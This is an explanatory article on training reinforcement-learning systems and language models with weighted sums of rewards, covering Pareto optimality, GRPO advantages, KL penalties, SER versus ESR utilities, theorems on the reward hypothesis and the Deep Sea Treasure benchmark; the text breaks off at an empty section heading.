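# Weighted sums of rewards in reinforcement learning and language-model alignment

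## What it means to train on a weighted sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to control robots, traffic lights and water reservoirs, and since the early 2020s companies have used it widely to shape how large language models answer their users. Most of these applications have more than one objective. For example, a reservoir should generate electricity and irrigate fields without flooding the shore, and a chatbot should be helpful, harmless and concise. Developers usually give each objective its own reward, multiply each reward by a number called its reward weight, and train the system on the total. Researchers call this linear scalarization, because the weighted sum is a linear function that turns the list of rewards into a single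 number, or scalar.

### Reward vectors, policies and values

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the multi-objective Markov decision process. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective case, in that it returns a reward vector, a list with one number per objective.

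A policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions. It may be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value vector of a policy π is the expected total of each reward when the system follows that policy:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{R}_{t}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{R}_t$ is the reward vector at step t. We can always compare two policies by value when there is a single reward, but with several rewards the values may not rank them, because one policy may do better on speed and the other on safety.

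Value vectors can still be partially ordered. One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy dominates it, and the value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) illustrates this with settings for a traffic signal. Each setting is scored on average delay per vehicle, in minutes with a minus sign so that higher is better, and on safety, from 0 to 10. A setting with (−8, 7) dominates one with (−12, 7), which is just as safe but four minutes slower. Neither (−8, 7) nor (−10, 9) dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how many minutes a point of safety is worth.

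Reward weights set that exchange rate. With weights of 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety, Röpke's two settings score 2.5 and 3.3, so the slower, safer setting wins. If the weights are swapped, the scores become −3.5 and −4.3, and the faster setting wins.

### Why an ordinary algorithm will do

Linear scalarization owes much of its popularity to a short piece of algebra. Write **w** for the list of reward weights and **w** · **R** for the weighted sum of a reward vector. Then for any policy:

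$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} &= \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{R}_{t}\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_{t})\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of the value vector. The second moves the weights inside the average, which is valid because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The result is the value of the same policy in an ordinary problem with one reward per step, **w** · **R**. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Multiplying that equation by the weights gives the Bellman equation of a single-reward problem.

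A team with five rewards therefore needs no special method. It can compute their weighted sum in one line of code and train on the result with its existing single-reward algorithm. The best policy for that summed reward is also the policy whose value vector has the highest weighted sum.

The identity holds only if all the rewards share one discount factor and the function that combines them is linear. Suppose a system earns rewards of (1, 0) at its first step and (0, 1) at its second, without discounting, and the designers care about the smaller of the two totals. The totals are (1, 1), so the smaller is 1, but the smaller reward at each step is 0, and these minimums sum to 0. An algorithm trained on the minimum at each step would optimize something other than what the designers want. A weighted sum is the same whether the rewards are combined at each step or after totaling.

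The identity also can't be used to predict how behaviour will change when a weight changes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to double a power plant's average output. Doubling the reward weight on power may not double the output.

### Language models: reward models, the KL penalty and GRPO

The process above is simpler for a language model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual set-up treats a whole response as one action, and a prompt with its response as a complete episode. There is normally no next state and no discounting. The policy is the model's distribution over responses, and its value vector is the average reward vector of the responses it gives.

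Some rewards come from a rule. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or count the words in a reply. Qualities such as helpfulness have no such rule, and for these developers train a reward model, a neural network that learns to score responses from human or AI judgments. The judgments are usually comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The standard training method assumes that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

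$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only the difference matters: as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. A 2 from a helpfulness model and a 2 from a safety model have no common meaning that would make them equal amounts of anything.

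A reward model is also only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimization against it can go wrong. Lambert lists the symptoms, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language and a glut of special characters. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, a training cost for moving the model's distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. With several rewards the goal of training becomes

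$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves it less room to change in ways that increase reward. According to Lambert, most training from human feedback still used such a penalty in 2026. Some runs omit it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, using no KL penalty and taking its reward from a rule-based checker.

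Both of these systems need an algorithm that turns scores into updates. A common one is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, typically needs a second network about as large as the language model itself, whose job is to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them, and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

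$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response i, the number of group standard deviations by which its score is above or below the group average. The model writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a separate clipping rule limits the size of each update. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are identical. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question and set β to 0.04.

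The formula can also be used with several objectives. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual and most direct approach is to add the rewards, with weights if some matter more, and use the total as $r_i$.

If a team doubles all its reward weights, the total rewards and their standard deviation both double, so the GRPO advantages don't change and only the ratios between the weights matter. The overall scale also matters when the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in the PPO set-up that *DeepSeekMath* describes. Doubling every weight then halves the penalty's relative strength, which lets the model move further from the reference model, just as halving β would.

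### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks a question that carries some risk, and two rewards measure the helpfulness and safety of the response. The model can give one of three responses. Response a answers in full and ignores the risk, so its reward vector is (1, 0). Response b refuses and gets (0, 1). Response c gives a partial answer with a warning and gets (0.4, 0.4). The designers care more about helpfulness, so they choose weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

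| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | +1.37 |
| b: refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.98 |
| c: partial answer with warning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.39 |

The last column assumes a group that contains each response once, so the average score is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.17. (Some software divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which here gives 0.21 and shrinks the advantages to +1.12, −0.80 and −0.32 without changing their signs.) The update raises the probability of a and lowers that of b and c.

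The advantage of c depends on the other responses in its group. In a group of two refusals and one c, the average reward is 0.33 and c scores above it, so the update makes c more likely. As a turns up more often during training, the group average rises towards 0.7 and stays above c's reward from then on.

Yet neither a nor b dominates c. Response a scores 0 on safety against c's 0.4, and b scores 0 on helpfulness against c's 0.4. Comparing single responses therefore gives a designer no reason to rule out c. But a random policy that gives a half the time and b the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates c. Researchers call a policy or response supported if it scores highest under at least one choice of non-negative reward weights. Here a and b are supported and c is not, because c scores 0.4 under any weights that add up to 1, while the better of a and b always scores at least 0.5.

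### Where a weighting can enter

Developers apply reward weights during training, and the identity between weighted rewards and weighted values holds only for these weights. Developers can also apply a weighting to finished models. One way is to train a separate model for each reward and then average the models' parameters, the numbers inside their neural networks, in chosen proportions. (Engineers often call these parameters "weights" too, but they are unrelated to reward weights.) Lambert lists this kind of merging among the techniques behind recent models and gives Cohere's Command A as an example. Another way is to keep the models separate and combine their token probabilities as they generate text. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software mixes these probabilities before it draws a token.

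The same proportions can lead to very different behaviour depending on what they multiply, so a developer who reports only a "70–30 weighting" tells the reader rather little. Suppose one model always gives response a, with reward vector (1, 0), and another always gives b, with (0, 1), where each response is a single token for simplicity. Averaging their token probabilities 70 to 30 produces a system that gives a 70% of the time, with an average reward vector of (0.7, 0.3). Training on rewards weighted 0.7 and 0.3, with no KL penalty, pushes towards a model that gives a every time, with (1, 0). Averaging the two models' parameters 70 to 30 could produce either of these results or something else, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

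### Starting from the user's utility

In decision theory, the weights represent a user's utility function, which takes a vector of rewards and returns a number for how good that vector is for that user. Röpke assumes only that the user chooses between options as if they had such a function, even if they can't write it down. A weighted sum is the linear case, in which one objective always trades against another at the same rate, however much of each the user already has.

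Earlier work on multiple objectives often skipped this question and took the Pareto front as the thing to compute. Hayes and colleagues call that the axiomatic approach and argue against it. The front is typically too large and may be prohibitively expensive to find, and a good part of the effort can go into policies that the actual user would never want. Their alternative, the utility-based approach, lets knowledge about the user decide which set of policies is worth finding. It has five steps:

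1. Gather what is already known about the user's utility.
2. Decide which policies are acceptable, and in particular whether random ones are.
3. Work out from this which set of policies would be enough.
4. Choose an algorithm that finds that set.
5. If the set contains more than one policy, design a way for the user to pick.

Two of their cases show how much the answers can differ. When the objectives are quantities of goods for sale on an open market, prices act as reward weights and the utility is linear. If the prices are known and stable, one training run yields the policy the user needs. If they fluctuate, the user needs a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible set of prices. In medical treatment, patients would probably object to a policy that picks their medicine at random, which rules out mixtures like the half-and-half policy above. Each patient also experiences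 only one outcome, so a good average across patients doesn't help them.

One can apply the utility function before or after averaging. Scalarized expected return (SER) averages each reward first and then applies the utility function to the averages. Expected scalarized return (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode or response and then averages the results. The two always agree for a weighted sum, by the same algebra that justified adding the rewards. Because they can differ when the utility is nonlinear, anyone using such a utility has to specify SER or ESR.

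In practice many teams do none of this. They guess a set of rewards and penalties, train, look at the behaviour and adjust the numbers until it seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this loop "semi-blind". They also object that it lets engineers make decisions that belong to others, as when an engineer who tunes the reward for a reservoir settles a trade-off between farmers, power companies and people on the shore that a government should decide. As evidence that the loop can miss better policies, they point to two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than any in the first. The first team could not have known from its own results that better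 policies existed. Both studies concern the same control problem, so they don't show how much a typical team loses by stopping early.

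## Deciding whether a weighted sum expresses the preference

With reward weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, a gain of 0.1 in safety always makes up for a loss of about 0.043 in helpfulness, however safe the response already is. Before choosing weights, a designer should find out whether the people whose preferences count would trade at a constant rate. One way is to ask how much helpfulness they would give up to raise safety from 0 to 0.1, and how much to raise it from 0.9 to 1. If the answers are very different, their utility function isn't linear.

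Some preferences clearly fail this check. If a system must reach a safety threshold and should then be as helpful as possible, extra safety is worth a great deal of helpfulness below the threshold and none above it. If safety has strict priority, no gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Hayes and colleagues give the less obvious example of wind-farm operators, who balance power output against wear on the turbines. The operators often use a linear combination with coefficients based on their own experience, although their real preferences are probably nonlinear. Hayes and colleagues accept that the loss from this approximation may not matter much in some domains. The loss tends to be small when the candidate policies have similar scores, because a smooth utility function is nearly linear over a short range.

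A product is a simple example of a changing exchange rate. Suppose the designers think a response is worthless if it is either useless or unsafe, and they value it at

$$u(r_1, r_2) = r_1 \times r_2$$

where $r_1$ is helpfulness and $r_2$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. At (0.8, 0.2), a small gain in safety makes up for a loss of helpfulness four times as large. At (0.2, 0.8), it makes up for a loss only a quarter as large.

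### Averaging before or after applying the utility function

In symbols, with **R** for the total reward vector of one episode, scalarized expected return (SER) and expected scalarized return (ESR) are

$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{R}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

They agree for a weighted sum but not for the product, as the three responses from the previous section show:

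| Policy | Average rewards | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a (full answer) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always b (refusal) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Always c (partial answer with warning) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Half a, half b | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

Under SER, a policy that gives a with probability p and b otherwise is worth p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Including c lowers this maximum, because the two average scores then sum to less than 1. Under ESR, every mix of a and b is worth 0, because each response scores 0 on one objective. A policy that gives c with probability q is worth 0.16q, so the best policy always gives c.

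One criterion therefore favors a chatbot that tosses a coin between a reckless answer and a refusal, and the other favors the cautious partial answer. The choice between the criteria depends on whether good outcomes can make up for bad ones. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer tolerates some late arrivals as long as the commuter is usually on time. SER fits this case because early days compensate for late ones, but ESR would fit if the employer fined every late arrival. A person who asks a chatbot one risky question gets only one response, which is a reason to judge individual responses by ESR. SER suits quantities that the designers experience as averages. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a logistics company that cares about average delivery time and fuel use over many trips.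 SER depends only on the averages, as *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so it can't penalize a policy for erratic results.

The criteria can rank actions differently even when the policy isn't random. In a small problem that Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues constructed, the utility is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. Action 1 yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chances, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Action 2 always yields (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7, so action 1 is better under ESR. But the average outcome of action 1 is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so action 2 is better under SER. The researchers ran a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the expected return of each action, with 100 trials at each of many settings. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one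 trial ended with action 2. The algorithm stores average reward vectors, which don't contain the information needed to apply ESR.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another option, which is to apply the utility function to the reward vector at every time step and sum the results. This makes sense when a combination of rewards is bad in itself at the moment it occurs, as when a car drives fast near a pedestrian. When a whole response counts as one step, as in most language-model training, this is the same as ESR.

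### The argument over a single reward

Some prominent researchers doubt that several rewards are needed. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made the broader claim that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. They don't regard multiple objectives as an obstacle, because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They also argue that a method built for a special case, such as several objectives, rarely generalizes, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

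In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse the last argument. They argue that methods for vectors are more general, because a single reward is the special case in which the number of rewards is one. They add that a linear weighting can't reach every trade-off, and that no single number can represent some utilities, such as strict priority. They also argue that an agent that sees only the total has no basis for adapting when its users' priorities change, while an agent that sees each reward can learn about many possible priorities at once. Finally, they note that animals have separate drives on different time scales. For example, pain calls for an immediate response, but hunger can wait for hours.

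Not all of these arguments bear on the designer's question. The flexibility argument is a good reason to record rewards separately, but it would hold even if a weighted sum expressed today's preference perfectly. The evidence from animals is weaker. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) rejects the reward hypothesis but concedes that having many drives doesn't refute it. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and if their importance depends on the situation, the state can include it. Whether a weighted sum is enough depends on the form of the preference, and there are exact results about this.

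### What a single reward assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis is true. They start with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

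- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence.** If the designer prefers A to B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

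The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on decision theory in the 1940s. They already guarantee a utility for every history such that better gambles have higher average utility. They also guarantee a reward of a sort, since a designer can pay the agent, at each step, the change in the utility of its history so far. But computing that payment may require a complete memory of the past. The fifth axiom removes this need by giving the utility a recursive form. For a step x followed by a history h,

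$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\, u(h)$$

where r is the reward and γ acts as a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

The theorem also depends on how Bowling and colleagues interpret the hypothesis. They assume that goals are preferences over histories, whatever the environment. They take one policy to be at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes, the preference may switch back and forth before that point. They also require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. The theorem doesn't establish that real goals satisfy the axioms, so someone who rejects an axiom can accept the proof and still reject the hypothesis.

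Transitivity can fail in data from human judges, who may prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. No scoring of the three responses can reproduce this cycle, so no weighted sum of scores can either. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains models on several objectives from preference feedback, treats such cycles as a separate problem from having multiple objectives. Strict priority among objectives violates continuity. If safety comes first, a safe but useless response beats any gamble with even a tiny chance of an unsafe one, so no odds make the two equally preferred.

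Independence causes more trouble in practice, because limits on averages violate it. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate this with a small constrained problem, and the three responses can illustrate it too. If the designers require average safety of at least 0.4 and otherwise want as much helpfulness as possible, they prefer c to a, because a breaks the rule. But their preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with b, the refusal. The mix with c averages 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, while the mix with a averages 0.5 for both. Both mixes obey the rule, so the designers prefer the mix with a, which is more helpful. The product under SER also reverses the preference. It is 0.16 for c and 0 for a, but 0.14 for the mix with c and 0.25 for the mix with a.

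The designers may not be irrational to violate independence. The usual defence of independence is that once a gamble has come out one way, the outcomes that didn't happen shouldn't matter. That is persuasive for one user who receives one response, but less so for a company with a safety budget across a million users, because every outcome of the gamble happens to some user, and refusals in one place leave room for risk in another.

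The product under ESR satisfies independence because it is an average of utilities. For responses that count as a single step, a designer can use r₁ × r₂ as the reward, which gives 0.16 to c and 0 to a and b. A single reward can therefore express a preference for c, even though no weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks c first.

### When a single reward has to be a weighted sum

The two claims coincide when the designers care only about averages. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider any rule that ranks policies by their value vectors alone. A Markovian reward is one that depends only on the current state and action. Their theorem states that if some Markovian reward reproduces the rule's ranking of all policies, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards:

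$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

The new reward must use the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as the original problem.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value under any Markovian reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the ranking depends only on the value vector, two policies with the same value vector must also have the same value under the new reward. The new value is therefore linear and stays constant whenever the original values do, so it must be a weighted sum of the original values, possibly plus a constant. The technical part is showing that the available policies vary in enough directions for this argument to work.

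Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four familiar rules, and each turns out to be beyond any Markovian reward except in special cases:

| Rule for ranking policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Strict priority: compare the first objective, and use the next only to break ties | All rewards that make any difference rank policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
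| Worst case: compare the lowest of the expected rewards | One reward is never higher than the others, whatever the policy |
| Count how many objectives reach their thresholds | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do |
| Reach a threshold on one objective, then maximize another | Both rewards rank policies identically, or the threshold makes no difference |

The theorem requires the whole ranking of policies to match, but a designer may care only about the best policy. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. A reward of 1 for c and 0 for everything else would make c optimal, but the designer has to know beforehand that c is best. They require the whole ranking to match because training on hard problems rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.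 They leave open how much a team loses by approximating a nonlinear rule with a single reward.

The weights in the theorem may also be negative. With a weight of −1 on each objective, response c scores −0.8 and beats a and b, which each score −1. But those weights reward the model for being unhelpful and unsafe, so if it could also return an empty reply worth (0, 0), that reply would score 0 and beat all three.

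The empty reply also shows why the theorem doesn't cover ESR. A policy that gives a 40% of the time, b 40% and the empty reply 20% has average rewards of (0.4, 0.4), the same as always giving c. Under ESR, the product scores 0 for the first policy and 0.16 for the second. A rule that uses only value vectors could not distinguish the two policies.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group whose members, and the group as a whole, obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. With objectives in place of members, designers can ask whether they are indifferent between policies that have the same average on every objective, and whether their preference between two policies stays the same when each is mixed with the same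 third policy. Designers who answer yes to both, and who accept the other axioms, want a weighted sum. Those who care only about averages but reject the mixing condition need a nonlinear utility under SER, while those who accept the mixing condition but care about more than averages need one under ESR.

Attitudes to risk raise the same problem even with one objective. A designer might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and might try to express this by changing the reward at each step. In a second theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, their totals can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. The designer therefore cannot change the step rewards to make the new total, say, the logarithm of the original.

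They note that, as an exception, any transformation is possible if the environment is shaped like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. They consider this of little practical use, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would fail in a different one. Text generation has this tree shape, because the text so far records every earlier choice. Their objection is weaker here, since the training software has the complete response when it computes the reward.

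### Objectives with different discount factors

These results assume that all objectives share a discount factor. Designers may want different ones, for example when comfort matters mostly now and maintenance costs matter for years. Suppose the first objective has a discount factor of 0.99 and the second 0.9, and both start with equal weight. At step t the first is weighted by 0.99ᵗ and the second by 0.9ᵗ. The ratio of the first weight to the second is then 1.1ᵗ, which reaches 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty, so no fixed weighting of the step rewards can reproduce it.

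Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the danger with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The total values of some plans are:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
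| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent faces the same choice with the same weights every day, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. No combined preference can meet the theorem's conditions if the method of combination must work for all possible sets of objectives, including those with different discount factors. The theorem requires each objective's preferences, and the combined ones, to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also requires dynamic consistency, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. Finally, the combined preference must be indifferent whenever every objective is, and every objective must have some influence on it.

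The proof considers two policies that are equally good under the first objective but not under the second. Only the second objective affects that comparison, so the combined preference must use the second objective's discount factor. Swapping the objectives shows that it must also use the first's, which is impossible if the two factors differ. If all the discount factors are equal, a fixed weighted sum satisfies the conditions. Language models trained on single responses without discounting therefore avoid the problem, but a system that acts over many steps may not.

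### Restoring a single reward by enlarging the state

Defenders of a single reward can answer several of these results by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. Recording the full history is impractical for long tasks, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. However, Pitis shows that different discount factors require only one extra number per objective. Each time the agent acts, the software multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one round of play, the weights in the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working.

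Besides needing a larger state, this solution has the drawback that the initial preferences govern the whole future, and the objective with the higher discount factor eventually has almost all the influence. Pitis suggests a compromise that gradually pulls the weights back towards their current starting values but loses some consistency over time.

A similar method works for ESR. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the rewards accumulated so far to the state and rewards the agent at each step with the change in utility, corrected for discounting. These per-step rewards sum to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant, so ordinary algorithms can optimize that utility. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues point out that the state also needs the time step, because an agent can reach the same place with the same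 accumulated rewards at different times, and the best action may differ. The drawback is that the agent has to learn what to do for many combinations of place, time and past reward instead of only for each place.

Adding an episode's history to the state doesn't let a single reward express a nonlinear utility under SER. The value of a single reward is an average over episodes, so it satisfies independence whatever the state contains. With no KL penalty, a single reward also always has a best policy that isn't random, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* notes, while a constrained goal may have only random ones. In the product example, a, b and every mix of the two score 0.5 under equal weights, so the reward doesn't favor the even mix that SER requires. To get that mix from a single reward, the designer would have to let the state carry running averages from one user to the next, and the model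 might then refuse one person because it had answered the previous one.

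## Finding out which policies a weighted sum can reach

Designers who use a weighted sum usually expect to adjust the system's behavior by changing the weights. If the trained system is too cautious, they lower the weight on safety and train again. This works only if the policy they want is the best one under some choice of weights. That depends on where the policy's value vector lies relative to those of the other available policies, and on whether randomized policies are allowed.

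### The geometry of a weighted sum

We can plot each response in the running example as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. To maximize the sum, we slide this line outward, without turning it, until it reaches the last point. That point always lies on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around all the points.

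Response c, at (0.4, 0.4), lies below the line from a to b, which passes through (0.5, 0.5), so it loses under every weighting by at least 0.1. If c scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would win whenever the weight on helpfulness was between 0.4 and 0.6.

With five objectives nobody can draw the plot, but a small calculation does the same job. Suppose a team has measured the value vectors of several policies and wants to know whether one of them, **v**, is supported. It looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give **v** the largest possible lead over its closest rival:

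$$\max_{\mathbf{w}}\; \min_{i}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_i)$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the answer is zero or more, the policy is supported. For c the answer is −0.1, at equal weights, so c is not supported. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a negative answer also means that some random mix of the rivals beats the candidate on every objective by at least the absolute value of the answer. For c, that mix is half a and half b.

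### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers often demonstrate the failure with Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark that Peter Vamplew and colleagues designed. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 squares, 60 of which it can reach, and moves one square at a time. Each step gives a reward of -1 on the time objective. The episode ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, and the value of that treasure is the reward on the other objective. More valuable treasures are further away.

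The table lists the treasure values from Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé's *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and the length of the shortest route to each treasure. The last column is for a submarine that chooses at random before it sets off, going to the deepest treasure with probability q and to the nearest otherwise. On average, it takes 1 + 18q steps and collects 1 + 123q. The column shows the average amount it collects when its average number of steps equals the route length in that row.

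| Treasure | Steps | Average treasure from mixing the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

None of the ten routes dominates another, since every richer treasure takes longer to reach. But mixing the routes to the nearest and deepest treasures beats going to any of the eight in between, so none of those eight is supported. Without discounting, the submarine goes to the deepest treasure if the weight on treasure is above about 0.128, and to the nearest if it is lower.

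Van Moffaert and her co-authors used a discount factor of 0.9, which moves the threshold to about 0.30.

The experiment used 11 weightings in steps of 0.1, and the results fit that figure. The seven weightings with a treasure weight of 0.4 or more led to one policy, and the other four led to another. The weighted sum settled on the same two extreme policies in all 50 trials.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the experiment with a current software library. They trained Q-learning for 400,000 steps under each of the same 11 weightings, with the same discount factor, and averaged the results over ten trials. They compared the weighted sum with a nonlinear rule, Chebyshev scalarization, and with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated value vectors for each action and needs no weights. They also computed hypervolume, the area of the plot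 that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point.

| Method | Solutions found, of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarization | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Full front | 10 | 801.84 |

The treasure values and step counts above reproduce the hypervolume of the full front. They also explain why Pareto Q-learning missed one solution, the treasure of 24 in 13 steps. With discounting, its value is (6.78, −7.46), which is worse on both objectives than the (6.89, −6.13) for the treasure of 16 in nine steps. The discounted front therefore has only nine points, and Pareto Q-learning found them all.

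The weighted sum finds only two of the ten solutions but still reaches 97% of the maximum hypervolume, because these two extremes dominate most of the area by themselves. A team that tracks only hypervolume could miss that its weights produce just two behaviours.

The weighted sum did better in Shah and Jeewa's second environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes. It found 12 non-dominated solutions on average, compared with 9 for Chebyshev scalarization, and its hypervolume was 71.4, compared with 49. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for Four-Room, so the experiment can't show how many solutions either method missed.

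Results on Deep Sea Treasure also depend on the version. Cassimon and colleagues note that treasure values differ between publications, and that one group changed them to make the front convex, which removes the difficulty. MO-Gymnasium, a standard software library, uses a convex map by default, so an experimenter has to select the concave one to see weighted sums fail.

### Why random policies leave no gaps

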